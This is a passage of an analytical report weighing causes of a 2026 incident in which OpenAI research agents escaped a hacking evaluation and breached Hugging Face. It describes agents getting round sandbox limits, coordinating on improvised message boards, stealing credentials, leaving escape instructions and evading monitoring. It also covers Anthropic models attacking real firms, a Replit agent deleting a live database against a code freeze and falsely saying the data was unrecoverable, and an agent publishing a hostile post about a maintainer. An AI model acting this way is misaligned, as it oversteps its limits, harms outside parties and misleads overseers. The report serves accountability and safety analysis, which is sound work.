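If the cause lies in how developers train their models, the obvious remedy is research on training, which CNAS puts first. Scanlon and Egan describe alignment as more a science that still needs discoveries than an engineering problem that companies can rapidly scale up. They also want a legal duty to report serious incidents, and federal oversight that covers powerful models companies use only internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main source of technical expertise on advanced AI, has about $10 million a year. CNAS wants Congress to raise that to between $59 million and $100 million, the range that independent analyses recommend. Wildeford argues that testing models just before commercial release is not enough. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, because OpenAI never meant to release the model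 chiefly responsible.

Others want AI development to slow down or stop. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, responded to praise for OpenAI's openness by saying he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk. His group wants to end what it calls the race to replace humanity. Two representatives in Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down quickly. OpenAI accepted the need for "pacing capabilities when needed", and in late August it still had its largest planned training run on hold. The CNAS proposals do not include a general slowdown.

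If this explanation prevailed, alignment researchers would gain funding, outside evaluators would gain access, and developers could benefit too. OpenAI says that reward hacking is present in all current leading language models and that the risks need the attention of the whole industry. "It's not something you can solve overnight," says Kai Chen, the head of its alignment research team, in NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A scientific problem that every company shares has no obvious culprit and no deadline, so some critics charge that this language shields companies. CNAS also recommends that the government assure developers they can cooperate on alignment without breaking antitrust law, and that it remove legal barriers to sharing information about misalignment.

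The explanation also had a downside for OpenAI, which had to publish evidence that it had rewarded cheating during training. Some people who worry about misalignment are dissatisfied with the company's version. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI regards the problem as "mostly prosaic". The reward-based explanation also leads back to human decisions, since OpenAI chose the training tasks, the graders and how many agents to launch.

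## The case for corporate negligence as the cause

The case for negligence begins with OpenAI's decisions. The company set the agents' goals and ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products. For weeks before the attack, its staff saw signs that agents were getting around the limits of their test environment, but the company continued testing. On this view, it matters little why an agent tries to get out. A company that gives thousands of agents a hacking test should expect some to try, and is careless if it continues after finding that some have succeeded.

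A company can be negligent without meaning any harm. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, which is consistent with negligence. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, blames human error and hubris, which he connects to a race between the United States and China in which speed comes before safety.

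### The warnings, from May to July

Most of the evidence for negligence comes from OpenAI itself. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) arranged the same material into a 64-day sequence from 26 May to 29 July. Nearly all their dates match OpenAI's, but some of their descriptions are harsher than the record supports.

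They put the first observation on 26 May. OpenAI gives no exact date, saying that "around the same time" an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The board was in Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages. An agent had left the first note there on 12 May, asking for a missing file. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents used other people's exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small program there. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the later breach, and its report does not make clear whether anyone at the company noticed it at the time.

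On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on a network. The staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Nguyen and colleagues call this alert "overridden", which suggests that somebody in authority brushed it aside, whereas OpenAI says that the people on duty made the judgement after investigating. Nguyen and colleagues also assign to this date the totals of agents and messages that Wijk and colleagues counted for 8 to 13 July. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that the staff saw activity on that scale in June.

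The next warning was much clearer. Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory late on 4 July, and the next day responders found unauthorised user accounts and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, withdrew the login credential that many agents had shared, and blocked the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, an agent had reached the public internet through a different flaw, and the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems began on 11 July.

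Nguyen and colleagues end their sequence with a slow shutdown. OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July but did not report until 23 July that the whole family of research models was shut down. It stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, then found one more version still in light use and shut that down on 29 July. These dates are correct, but the late shutdown is the weakest part of the charge, because responders had begun stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours of the alert on 19 July, and by the next day nobody could start a new one. The strongest part is the decision to resume the evaluations on 7 July, which easily passes the but-for test. If OpenAI had kept them off for another week, there would have been no agents to attack Hugging Face that weekend.

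### What more care would have looked like

OpenAI's main defence is that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed, or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. This defence is weak for the company as a whole, because its on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June. The information had still not reached the right people eight days later, which is arguably a management failure in itself. OpenAI has since begun writing a protocol for reporting misaligned behaviour, which is also meant to settle who can decide to pause a test.

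OpenAI was also already doing some of the necessary monitoring elsewhere. It checked the chain of thought of agents that wrote code internally, but had given less attention to research workloads. By its own estimate, the monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also offers customers a tool in which a second model reviews risky actions. In a preliminary test, this tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record of the attack tested. OpenAI knew what to look for when it made both checks, so the results probably overstate how well the tools would have worked, but they still make it difficult to argue that no practical precaution existed.

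Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted by Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*, thinks OpenAI relied too much on a judgement of the model's intent made when the test started. A long-running task can create new risks as the agent gains abilities, and he says each change should prompt staff to reconsider whether the task should continue. By that standard, the events of 5 July required OpenAI to reconsider whether ExploitGym was safe to run at all, not just how to repair Artifactory.

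Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models may have crossed into a risk category for which the company's internal policy required a temporary pause in development. If they are right, critics can also judge OpenAI's care by its own rules.

### How foreseeable the attack was

Many people had foreseen this kind of trouble in general terms. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, notes that researchers had warned for years that AI systems could do unpredictable and unintended things. METR had already reported the cheating on its hardest tasks a few months before the attack, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

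OpenAI's knowledge in early July was much more specific than general warnings, which prove little about a particular decision. There may have been other warnings too. Platformer quotes a Reuters report in which unnamed people describe an agent that left instructions on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, apparently for future versions of itself. One of them said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish a link between these cases and the July attack, so they are weaker evidence than the dated alerts.

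The charge about 27 June has a reasonable answer, because agents in a hacking test were scanning a network, and a tired engineer could easily have taken that for the test working as intended. People who know the outcome also tend to see the early signs as clearer than they were. OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some signals could have prompted an earlier response. That excuse is weaker for 5 July, when responders knew that somebody had taken administrator control of a service the test's isolation depended on.

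OpenAI had chosen or observed each of the factors it blames for the attack, though the combination may have been unexpected. It calls the attack an outlier, produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks in the evaluation, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goals. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence, and gave some agents far more room to reason than its products allow. Its staff had seen the message board weeks earlier.

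Every developer has now read about the July incident, in which agents escaped from a hacking test into another company's systems. Whether or not that incident was negligent, a negligence case would be much easier to make after a second attack of the same kind.

### "Rogue" and "misaligned" as a shield

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". Their article summarises a report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which examines the incident in terms of "AI model hazards". They define these as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" for which companies can be held accountable. Examples would include a login credential shared by many agents and a response team with no clear rule for stopping a test. The term shifts attention from the model's character to the conditions in which a company runs it, which an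 inspector can check.

Nguyen and colleagues also have a tactical reason for wanting investigators to start with who designed the test environment, who received the alerts and who decided to continue. They argue that an investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did has to explore a new and difficult scientific question. This helps the company defend itself by claiming that nobody could have anticipated the attack, and therefore that nobody was negligent.

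Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a similar charge more forcefully. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, she says that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of autonomy helps OpenAI by relieving it of responsibility and making its products look extremely powerful. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also calls such language convenient for AI companies. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the language may be meant to blur people's ideas of what AI can do. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, mentions the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in an account of those who criticised OpenAI or asked it for more detail in the first days.

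The charge has some support in OpenAI's own writing. Its public summary says that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", without mentioning anything its employees did. But OpenAI also published the dates its critics rely on, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted only to hide behind its models. Some critics also overstate their case. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by Governance Intelligence, is right that switching off safeguards is a human decision, but wrong to add that the AI followed its instructions, because these covered only one vulnerability per agent. Khlaaf's "perfectly" is also too strong if it refers to ordinary repairs, because the agents got out on 8 July through a flaw that nobody knew about, although stopping the tests or cutting every network connection would have prevented this.

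A more serious difficulty with the tactical argument is that, to show OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, an investigator has to show what its agents had been doing in May and June. So the best proof of negligence on 7 July is a record of model behaviour. Investigators can start with management's decisions, as advised, but they will eventually need the evidence about the models.

### When several laboratories fail

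Anthropic's agents also broke into outside systems, and Meta made a similar disclosure, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. This makes carelessness at OpenAI alone a less natural explanation. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research draws the opposite conclusion to Khlaaf's. Developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their models behaving like this, he told Scientific American, "and they still can't do it". If the best-funded companies in the field all fail, the problem may be hard, and the companies may not have been careless.

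Hobbhahn's argument is persuasive about training, but it doesn't excuse what the companies did with models they had been unable to fix. Anthropic's test environments were open to the internet "due to a misunderstanding", which is an ordinary mistake. OpenAI restarted a test two days after finding that somebody had taken over part of its infrastructure. These lapses have little in common except the kind of agent involved, so they look like separate failures of care, although the agents' shared tendency looks like a hard scientific problem.

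A company can be negligent even if its competitors took the same precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found against the owners of two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

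### A careless company with a misaligned system

The simplest reply to Nguyen and colleagues is that the two explanations are compatible. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* compares an AI agent to a dog that bites someone. The owner is at fault for not training the dog or keeping it away from people, and "it's never done that before" is no excuse. The comparison is meant to blame the owner, but it works only because dogs have some tendency to bite, since nobody would need to restrain a harmless animal. An owner who knows that his dog bites also has to take more care than one who doesn't know.

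CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to the company's technical report, the research agents that set up the new message board on 8 July had been trained while the old board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. If the company had closed those channels when its staff first saw them in late May, the model might have learned less of the behaviour that it showed in July. OpenAI's carelessness may therefore have helped to cause the misalignment, in addition to leaving it uncontained.

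The two sides still disagree about whether good management would be enough. Khlaaf's position implies that a competent company could run these tests safely. Many who blame misalignment expect more capable agents to defeat any precautions such a company takes. What happened in July can't settle this, because OpenAI had not taken those precautions.

### Remedies, and who gains from them

The negligence explanation is attractive partly because authorities can act on it without first agreeing on a theory of machine behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee, a coalition of state attorneys general and individual attorneys general in four states. California's attorney general has served a subpoena, and Florida's has asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that restrains a company while a case continues. Findings of carelessness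 could lead to fines, damages and compulsory audits.

Others want new duties. David Hoffman, a Duke University professor, calls the attack a governance failure and wants external oversight of tests on the most advanced models, according to a summary of his argument by Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) in *AI Governance*. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) agrees with CNAS that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler gives the reason for such a duty by comparing the attack to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board.

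Some existing laws would require more than carelessness for criminal penalties. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the main British offence of unauthorised access requires intent, so it may not cover companies that negligently or recklessly release a dangerous system. The Tech Policy Press article on criminal liability proposes a new corporate offence for preventable harm.

If negligence were accepted as the cause, injured companies, regulators and more careful competitors would benefit, mostly at OpenAI's expense. The rest of the industry might lose less than if misalignment were accepted as the cause, since a finding that one company ran its tests badly is no reason to restrict how others train their models. Negligence law also provides no remedy if a company takes every reasonable precaution and its agents still escape. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*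 (Porcaro, 2026) proposes covering that case with strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless.

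## The case for a software or configuration fault as the cause

An engineer can treat the record of OpenAI's carelessness as a list of repairs, starting with the shared login credential and the flaws in the software package server. On this view, the harm was made possible by ordinary defects that security engineers already know how to prevent. They can start the repairs without first explaining why the agents acted as they did or judging the company's management.

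In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He mainly argues that the agents' methods were old. They exploited a flaw, stole credentials and used those to reach more machines, as human intruders have done for decades. The old defences therefore still apply. A company can block the techniques attackers use to exploit flaws, which also works against flaws nobody has discovered yet. It can also guard its logins and reduce the number of paths between sensitive systems and the internet. The attack was also noisy, and Hugging Face's existing detection tools caught it.

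Mogull (2026), chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices, went through the same steps and found that practitioners would recognise all of them. "This is Tuesday," he writes in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*. He would run such tests on a network divided into sections, with strict limits on outgoing connections and as much suspicion as a laboratory that runs computer viruses to study them.

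Anthropic's July disclosure fits the argument even better, because its models could reach the internet without exploiting a flaw. They then got into real companies through weak passwords and a debugging page that exposed credentials. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, the critic of the word "rogue", compares OpenAI's agents to a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open, which will go to the park if the easiest ball to find is there.

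Security has never depended on changing the attacker. Companies can't make human hackers honest, so they build systems that are hard for dishonest people to enter. The obvious objection to blaming a software or configuration fault is that fixing it doesn't change the AI agent, but if the same controls stop the agent, its motives don't matter to the people securing the system.

### Replit's deleted database

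In July 2025 an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software trade. Lemkin was "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI system instead of writing the code. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent destroyed records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies after some of its database queries came back empty. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he restored it himself.

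Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described the deletion as a fault in the product, though misalignment seems a natural description of an agent that ignores eleven warnings. In a post that NDTV reproduces, he wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Masad's team spent the weekend starting to separate the two "to prevent this categorically", as The Stack quotes him.

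Masad announced a fix within three days, and it is still in place. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database and the published app uses another, so the agent's ordinary work doesn't directly change live data. SaaStr accepts that this separation would have prevented the loss entirely. It works whether the agent misread, forgot or disregarded the freeze.

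Replit also treated the false statement about recovery as a fault. The agent had lacked access to the company's internal documents on backups, so Replit gave it access. This diagnosis may well be right, since a model without the relevant facts often produces false statements. It was harder to stop the agent from ignoring a freeze. Replit added a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans, but SaaStr complains that customers still had no way to enforce a freeze while the agent was working.

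Two months later, Replit (2025) introduced a setting that controls how independently its agent works, with a top level that it described as "completely autonomous planning". This was consistent with its diagnosis that the deletion happened because two databases were not separated. If that was the cause, Replit had no reason to restrict the agent once it had separated them. It would probably have been slower to offer more autonomy if it had blamed the agent's disregard of instructions.

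### Amazon and "user error"

Amazon went further and denied that AI caused an interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The Financial Times had reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, which summarises the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on.

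Amazon replied on its own site that the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. According to Amazon, somebody had set up a role (a bundle of permissions) wrongly, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false". It didn't address the reported decision to delete the environment in its reply.

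Amazon had told the newspaper that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that no person did. Both points are fair because they rest on different comparisons. Amazon compares the faulty role with a correct one, under which neither Kiro nor an engineer could have done the damage. Gizmodo compares Kiro with an engineer who has the same excessive permissions and who might have hesitated before deleting a live environment. Deciding between them would require knowing how often engineers with such permissions do what Kiro reportedly did. Outsiders can't find out, since AWS never released its internal report and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

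The remedy fits Amazon's diagnosis, though perhaps not perfectly. AWS now requires peer review for access to live systems, which guards against mistakes by people and software. But if the rule covers what an agent does with that access, it reduces the agent's autonomy, which Amazon says wasn't the problem.

Amazon also had a commercial interest in protecting Kiro's reputation. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company sells Kiro by subscription and had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use among its staff. By calling the cause "user error", Amazon blamed an employee for an accident with a tool that management was pressing employees to use.

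### Why a fault is a convenient cause

A company can announce that it has repaired a fault. Irregular, the contractor that ran the evaluations in which Anthropic's models attacked outsiders, did this in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The statement traces the public disclosures to one underlying issue and assures readers that "there are no active issues today". Nobody could honestly give that assurance about misalignment. It is especially useful to a testing firm, whose customers need to know when they can resume testing, and to developers with investors to reassure. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) points out that when Anthropic disclosed its incidents, both it and OpenAI were preparing stock-market listings at expected values above $1 trillion.

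Insurers would probably like this explanation too. An insurer can ask whether a customer keeps its test and live databases apart, and charge more if the answer is no. It has no comparable way to check whether an agent will ignore an instruction on the hundredth day of use.

When a fault is given as the cause, whoever owns the faulty system tends to get the blame. Three developers pointed to the contractor Irregular. OpenAI wrote of a "testing-environment misconfiguration", and Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", both quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026). Anthropic was more generous at first, describing a misunderstanding between itself and its partner and promising to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A day later, Nolan's article in Fortune called it a misconfiguration by Irregular. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized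 System Access* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database, also omits the shared misunderstanding. It identifies Irregular as the manager of the tests and gives a misconfigured environment as the cause.

Irregular pointed to one of the victims, writing that the real domain whose name matched its fictional target "lacked several common security practices", so most leading models could easily exploit it. It concluded that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. The company behind the domain had never agreed to take part in a test. Similarly, The Stack partly blames the customer, Lemkin, for the Replit affair, because he believed the agent when it told him the data was gone.

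The charge against Irregular is accurate but incomplete. Keeping models off the internet during a test takes "basic control measures", the security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt says in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). But the developers chose the contractor, switched off their models' filters and didn't check the connection themselves, though they could have, so the contractor's mistake doesn't rebut a charge of negligence against them. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

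Even a specific fault can be hard to identify. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says Irregular's account gives three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and people registering new domains all the time. He argues that only one can be the operative cause, and that Irregular's promise to keep rechecking names would help only with the last. He also objects that a shared root cause doesn't turn several attacks into one incident.

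### What a patch removes

The open connection rarely led to an attack. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's six harmful runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed in July. This rarity supports both sides, since modest precautions might catch most of the behaviour, but an open connection was evidently not enough to produce an attack, and something else must have set those few runs apart.

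In two of Anthropic's three July cases, the model couldn't reach its intended target and looked elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 did so even though Irregular's instructions had listed the internal addresses where the target was supposed to be. In the third case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its malicious package, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to find a free number, then to get money to pay for one, and failed at both. It then found an email provider that didn't require a number. Each obstacle worked as a small patch would, and the model got past all of them.

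The OpenAI record shows the same pattern on a larger scale, with agents escaping through a new flaw within days of a repair. The Record distinguishes that genuine escape from the misconfiguration in the Irregular cases. AISI's incident involved neither kind of fault, because the internet access was deliberate.

A patch works best when it removes a whole class of actions. Replit's separation of databases does this for the agent's normal sessions. Irregular has decided to cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to an unnamed source cited by Semafor. Such restrictions make systems less useful, even in tests, because Irregular says some tests need internet access to be realistic. Where access has to stay, engineers have to close one route at a time.

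Several people who make the containment argument concede this. Mogull calls the Hugging Face attack "a textbook alignment failure" and warns that a control which approves actions one by one would have approved every step of it. He thinks laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a better model for such tests than software quality checks. Irregular believes existing safeguards, properly applied, would prevent most incidents like its own, but admits this may not hold for stronger models. Anthropic leaned towards an operational failure as the cause in July and later added failures of alignment. It writes that containment and monitoring don't address why a model acted as it did.

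Those who blame a fault can still reasonably reply that the tendency to cheat may itself come from bugs. Anthropic found that defective training tasks, like those in OpenAI's records, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. In a later experiment, it trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. If training on flawed tasks causes misconduct, fixing those tasks is ordinary engineering done at an earlier stage.

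This reply is persuasive about the remedy, but accepting it means dropping the claim that the model's behaviour is irrelevant. The repairs are also harder than moving a database. Before the freeze, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed real defects as false alarms. The company doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

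### Patches, test standards and voluntary codes

Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The default is a sealed environment, which the tester verifies before each evaluation. The tester should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and should confirm that the task has a solution. The prompt should give boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds. Irregular plans a white paper on similar standards for the whole field.

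None of this limits what a developer may train, which is much of the reason this explanation appeals to the industry. Developers could continue much as before, and the better testing contractors would win business from the worse ones. Sophos sells security products, and the Cloud Security Alliance promotes its own list of AI controls, so both would gain if companies treated such incidents as security problems. People who want new laws would lose an argument, because an industry that has already repaired the defect can say it needs no regulator.

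Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, doubts that current standards are good enough. He told Semafor that a tester can follow every best practice and still probably need new ones. Voluntary repairs are also hard for outsiders to check. Woodward complains that, in its account, Irregular gives no dates for its corrective measures, names nobody responsible for them and offers no criteria for verifying that they worked.

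## The case for human misuse as the cause

The case for misuse as the cause is that a person supplied the intent to do harm, and that intent should decide who is to blame. Someone who plans a killing with a chatbot's help is a killer, just as they would be if they had used a road map. Repairs and better test environments do little to prevent this kind of harm, because the system is working as designed when the person uses it to hurt somebody.

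Ordinary morality and legal tradition both support treating human misuse as the cause. Hart and Honoré, the legal philosophers behind the "intuitive lawyer" view of causal judgment, argued that when a person freely and deliberately does harm, people usually trace the cause back no further than that act. A chemist who sells arsenic to a poisoner makes the murder possible, but few people would say that the chemist caused it. Millions of people also use the same chatbots without harming anyone, so when one case ends in violence, the obvious difference is the user. In practical terms, if courts and the public accepted "the AI did it" as an explanation, anyone who ran an agent would have an excuse.

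The argument for blaming human misuse is strongest when the users are skilled adults who set out to defeat a system's safeguards, such as the state-backed hackers who, according to Anthropic, misused Claude. The best-known court cases support it much less.

### The misuse defence in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its answer to the lawsuit, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, and described his use as unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable or improper. It also accused him of breaking several of its terms of use, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm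 or to bypass its protective measures.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the family's lawyer called OpenAI's response "disturbing". The parents acknowledge that ChatGPT gave their son a suicide hotline number several times, but they say he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in their son's messages.

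The most important word in OpenAI's list is "unforeseeable". California's standard jury instruction on product misuse excuses a manufacturer only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. The terms of use are poor evidence that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids a use has already thought of it. The rule that made Raine's conversations unauthorised therefore also makes it hard to call them unforeseeable. The hotline messages also suggest that OpenAI foresaw such conversations, although they show that it took some precautions.

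The moral argument that a wrongdoer is more to blame than a toolmaker is also weak here, because the person OpenAI accuses of misuse is the one who died.

OpenAI gave a different explanation when California sued it in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson spoke of "misaligned model activity" and a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The two explanations are consistent, because no outsider had directed the agents in this attack and OpenAI had no user to blame. In both cases, though, the company emphasised a cause other than its own management.

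### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two members of her family and six people at a secondary school, then herself. Nobody doubts that she did it deliberately, so the case should be a clear example of misuse, but by late September OpenAI faced 38 American lawsuits over the shooting, including one from the provincial government.

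The plaintiffs' case depends on events eight months before the shooting. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Fortune reports that the company said it considered telling the police but decided not to. It banned the account, and the shooter opened another. The province's complaint, described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, also alleges that the reviewers who read the chats concluded that the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral to the authorities, but that OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold".

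British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 September. The suit alleges negligence, liability for a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province wants compensation for "not just foreseeable but known harm", including the cost of a new school.

OpenAI says it saw no evidence of an imminent attack in June 2025. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* reports that Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police, and that OpenAI would have reported the account under rules it adopted later. The families' lawyers allege that it kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". The allegation helps both sides. If there are thousands of similar accounts and hardly any of their users attack anyone, one flagged account was weak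 evidence that its user would. But a company with thousands of such accounts can hardly claim that it never expected a user to plan violence.

Almost every fact in this record supports either misuse or negligence, depending on what OpenAI could foresee. The ban shows that the company forbade what the shooter was doing, but also that it was worried enough to protect its own service and went no further. The second account shows either that the shooter evaded a reasonable measure or that the measure was useless. If nobody at OpenAI had noticed the first account, misuse would be the natural description, and the plaintiffs would have to argue that the company should have been looking.

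A court could find OpenAI liable without treating the shooter as any less guilty. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, a third person's crime doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that crime was likely.

The but-for test is harder for the plaintiffs to meet. The province says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (the Royal Canadian Mounted Police). The call would have done so only if the police had taken it seriously and done something whose effect lasted for eight months. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its motions to dismiss the families' suits, argues that the case involves British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The company makes this argument to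 have the cases heard in Canada, where Gulf News notes that damages would probably be much smaller, but in doing so it has also listed other institutions that might have stopped the shooter.

The province argued in November that its own case should stay in California because the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). OpenAI refused to show provincial officials the chats, so they may have to rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence.

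The logs bear on whether ChatGPT was only a tool. "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" said the plaintiffs' lawyer Jay Edelson, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). The province alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts, and it criticises an OpenAI guideline that models should "assume best intentions". If the logs show that ChatGPT encouraged her, the comparison with a road map fails. If they show that she described violence and ChatGPT gave her no help, the province is left mainly with its claim that OpenAI failed to warn. Before the province filed, Lee wrote in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that its legal theory was new and the obstacles were real.

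### The person behind MJ Rathbun

In another case from February 2026, the public learned what an AI agent had done before it learned about the person behind it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Of the 18 incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid collected, this is the only one from ordinary public use. Willison wrote on 12 February that the agent was autonomous enough to have responded to the rejection with the post. Nobody had yet said who ran it.

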